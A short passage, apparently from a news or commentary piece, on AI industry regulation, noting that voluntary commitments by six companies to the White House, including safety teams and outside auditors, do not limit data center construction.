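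Public hostility could help such a bill pass, since politicians risk less by regulating an unpopular industry. For now, the companies' commitments are mostly voluntary. Reuters reported on December 3 that six of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Neither step limits how many data centers they can build.
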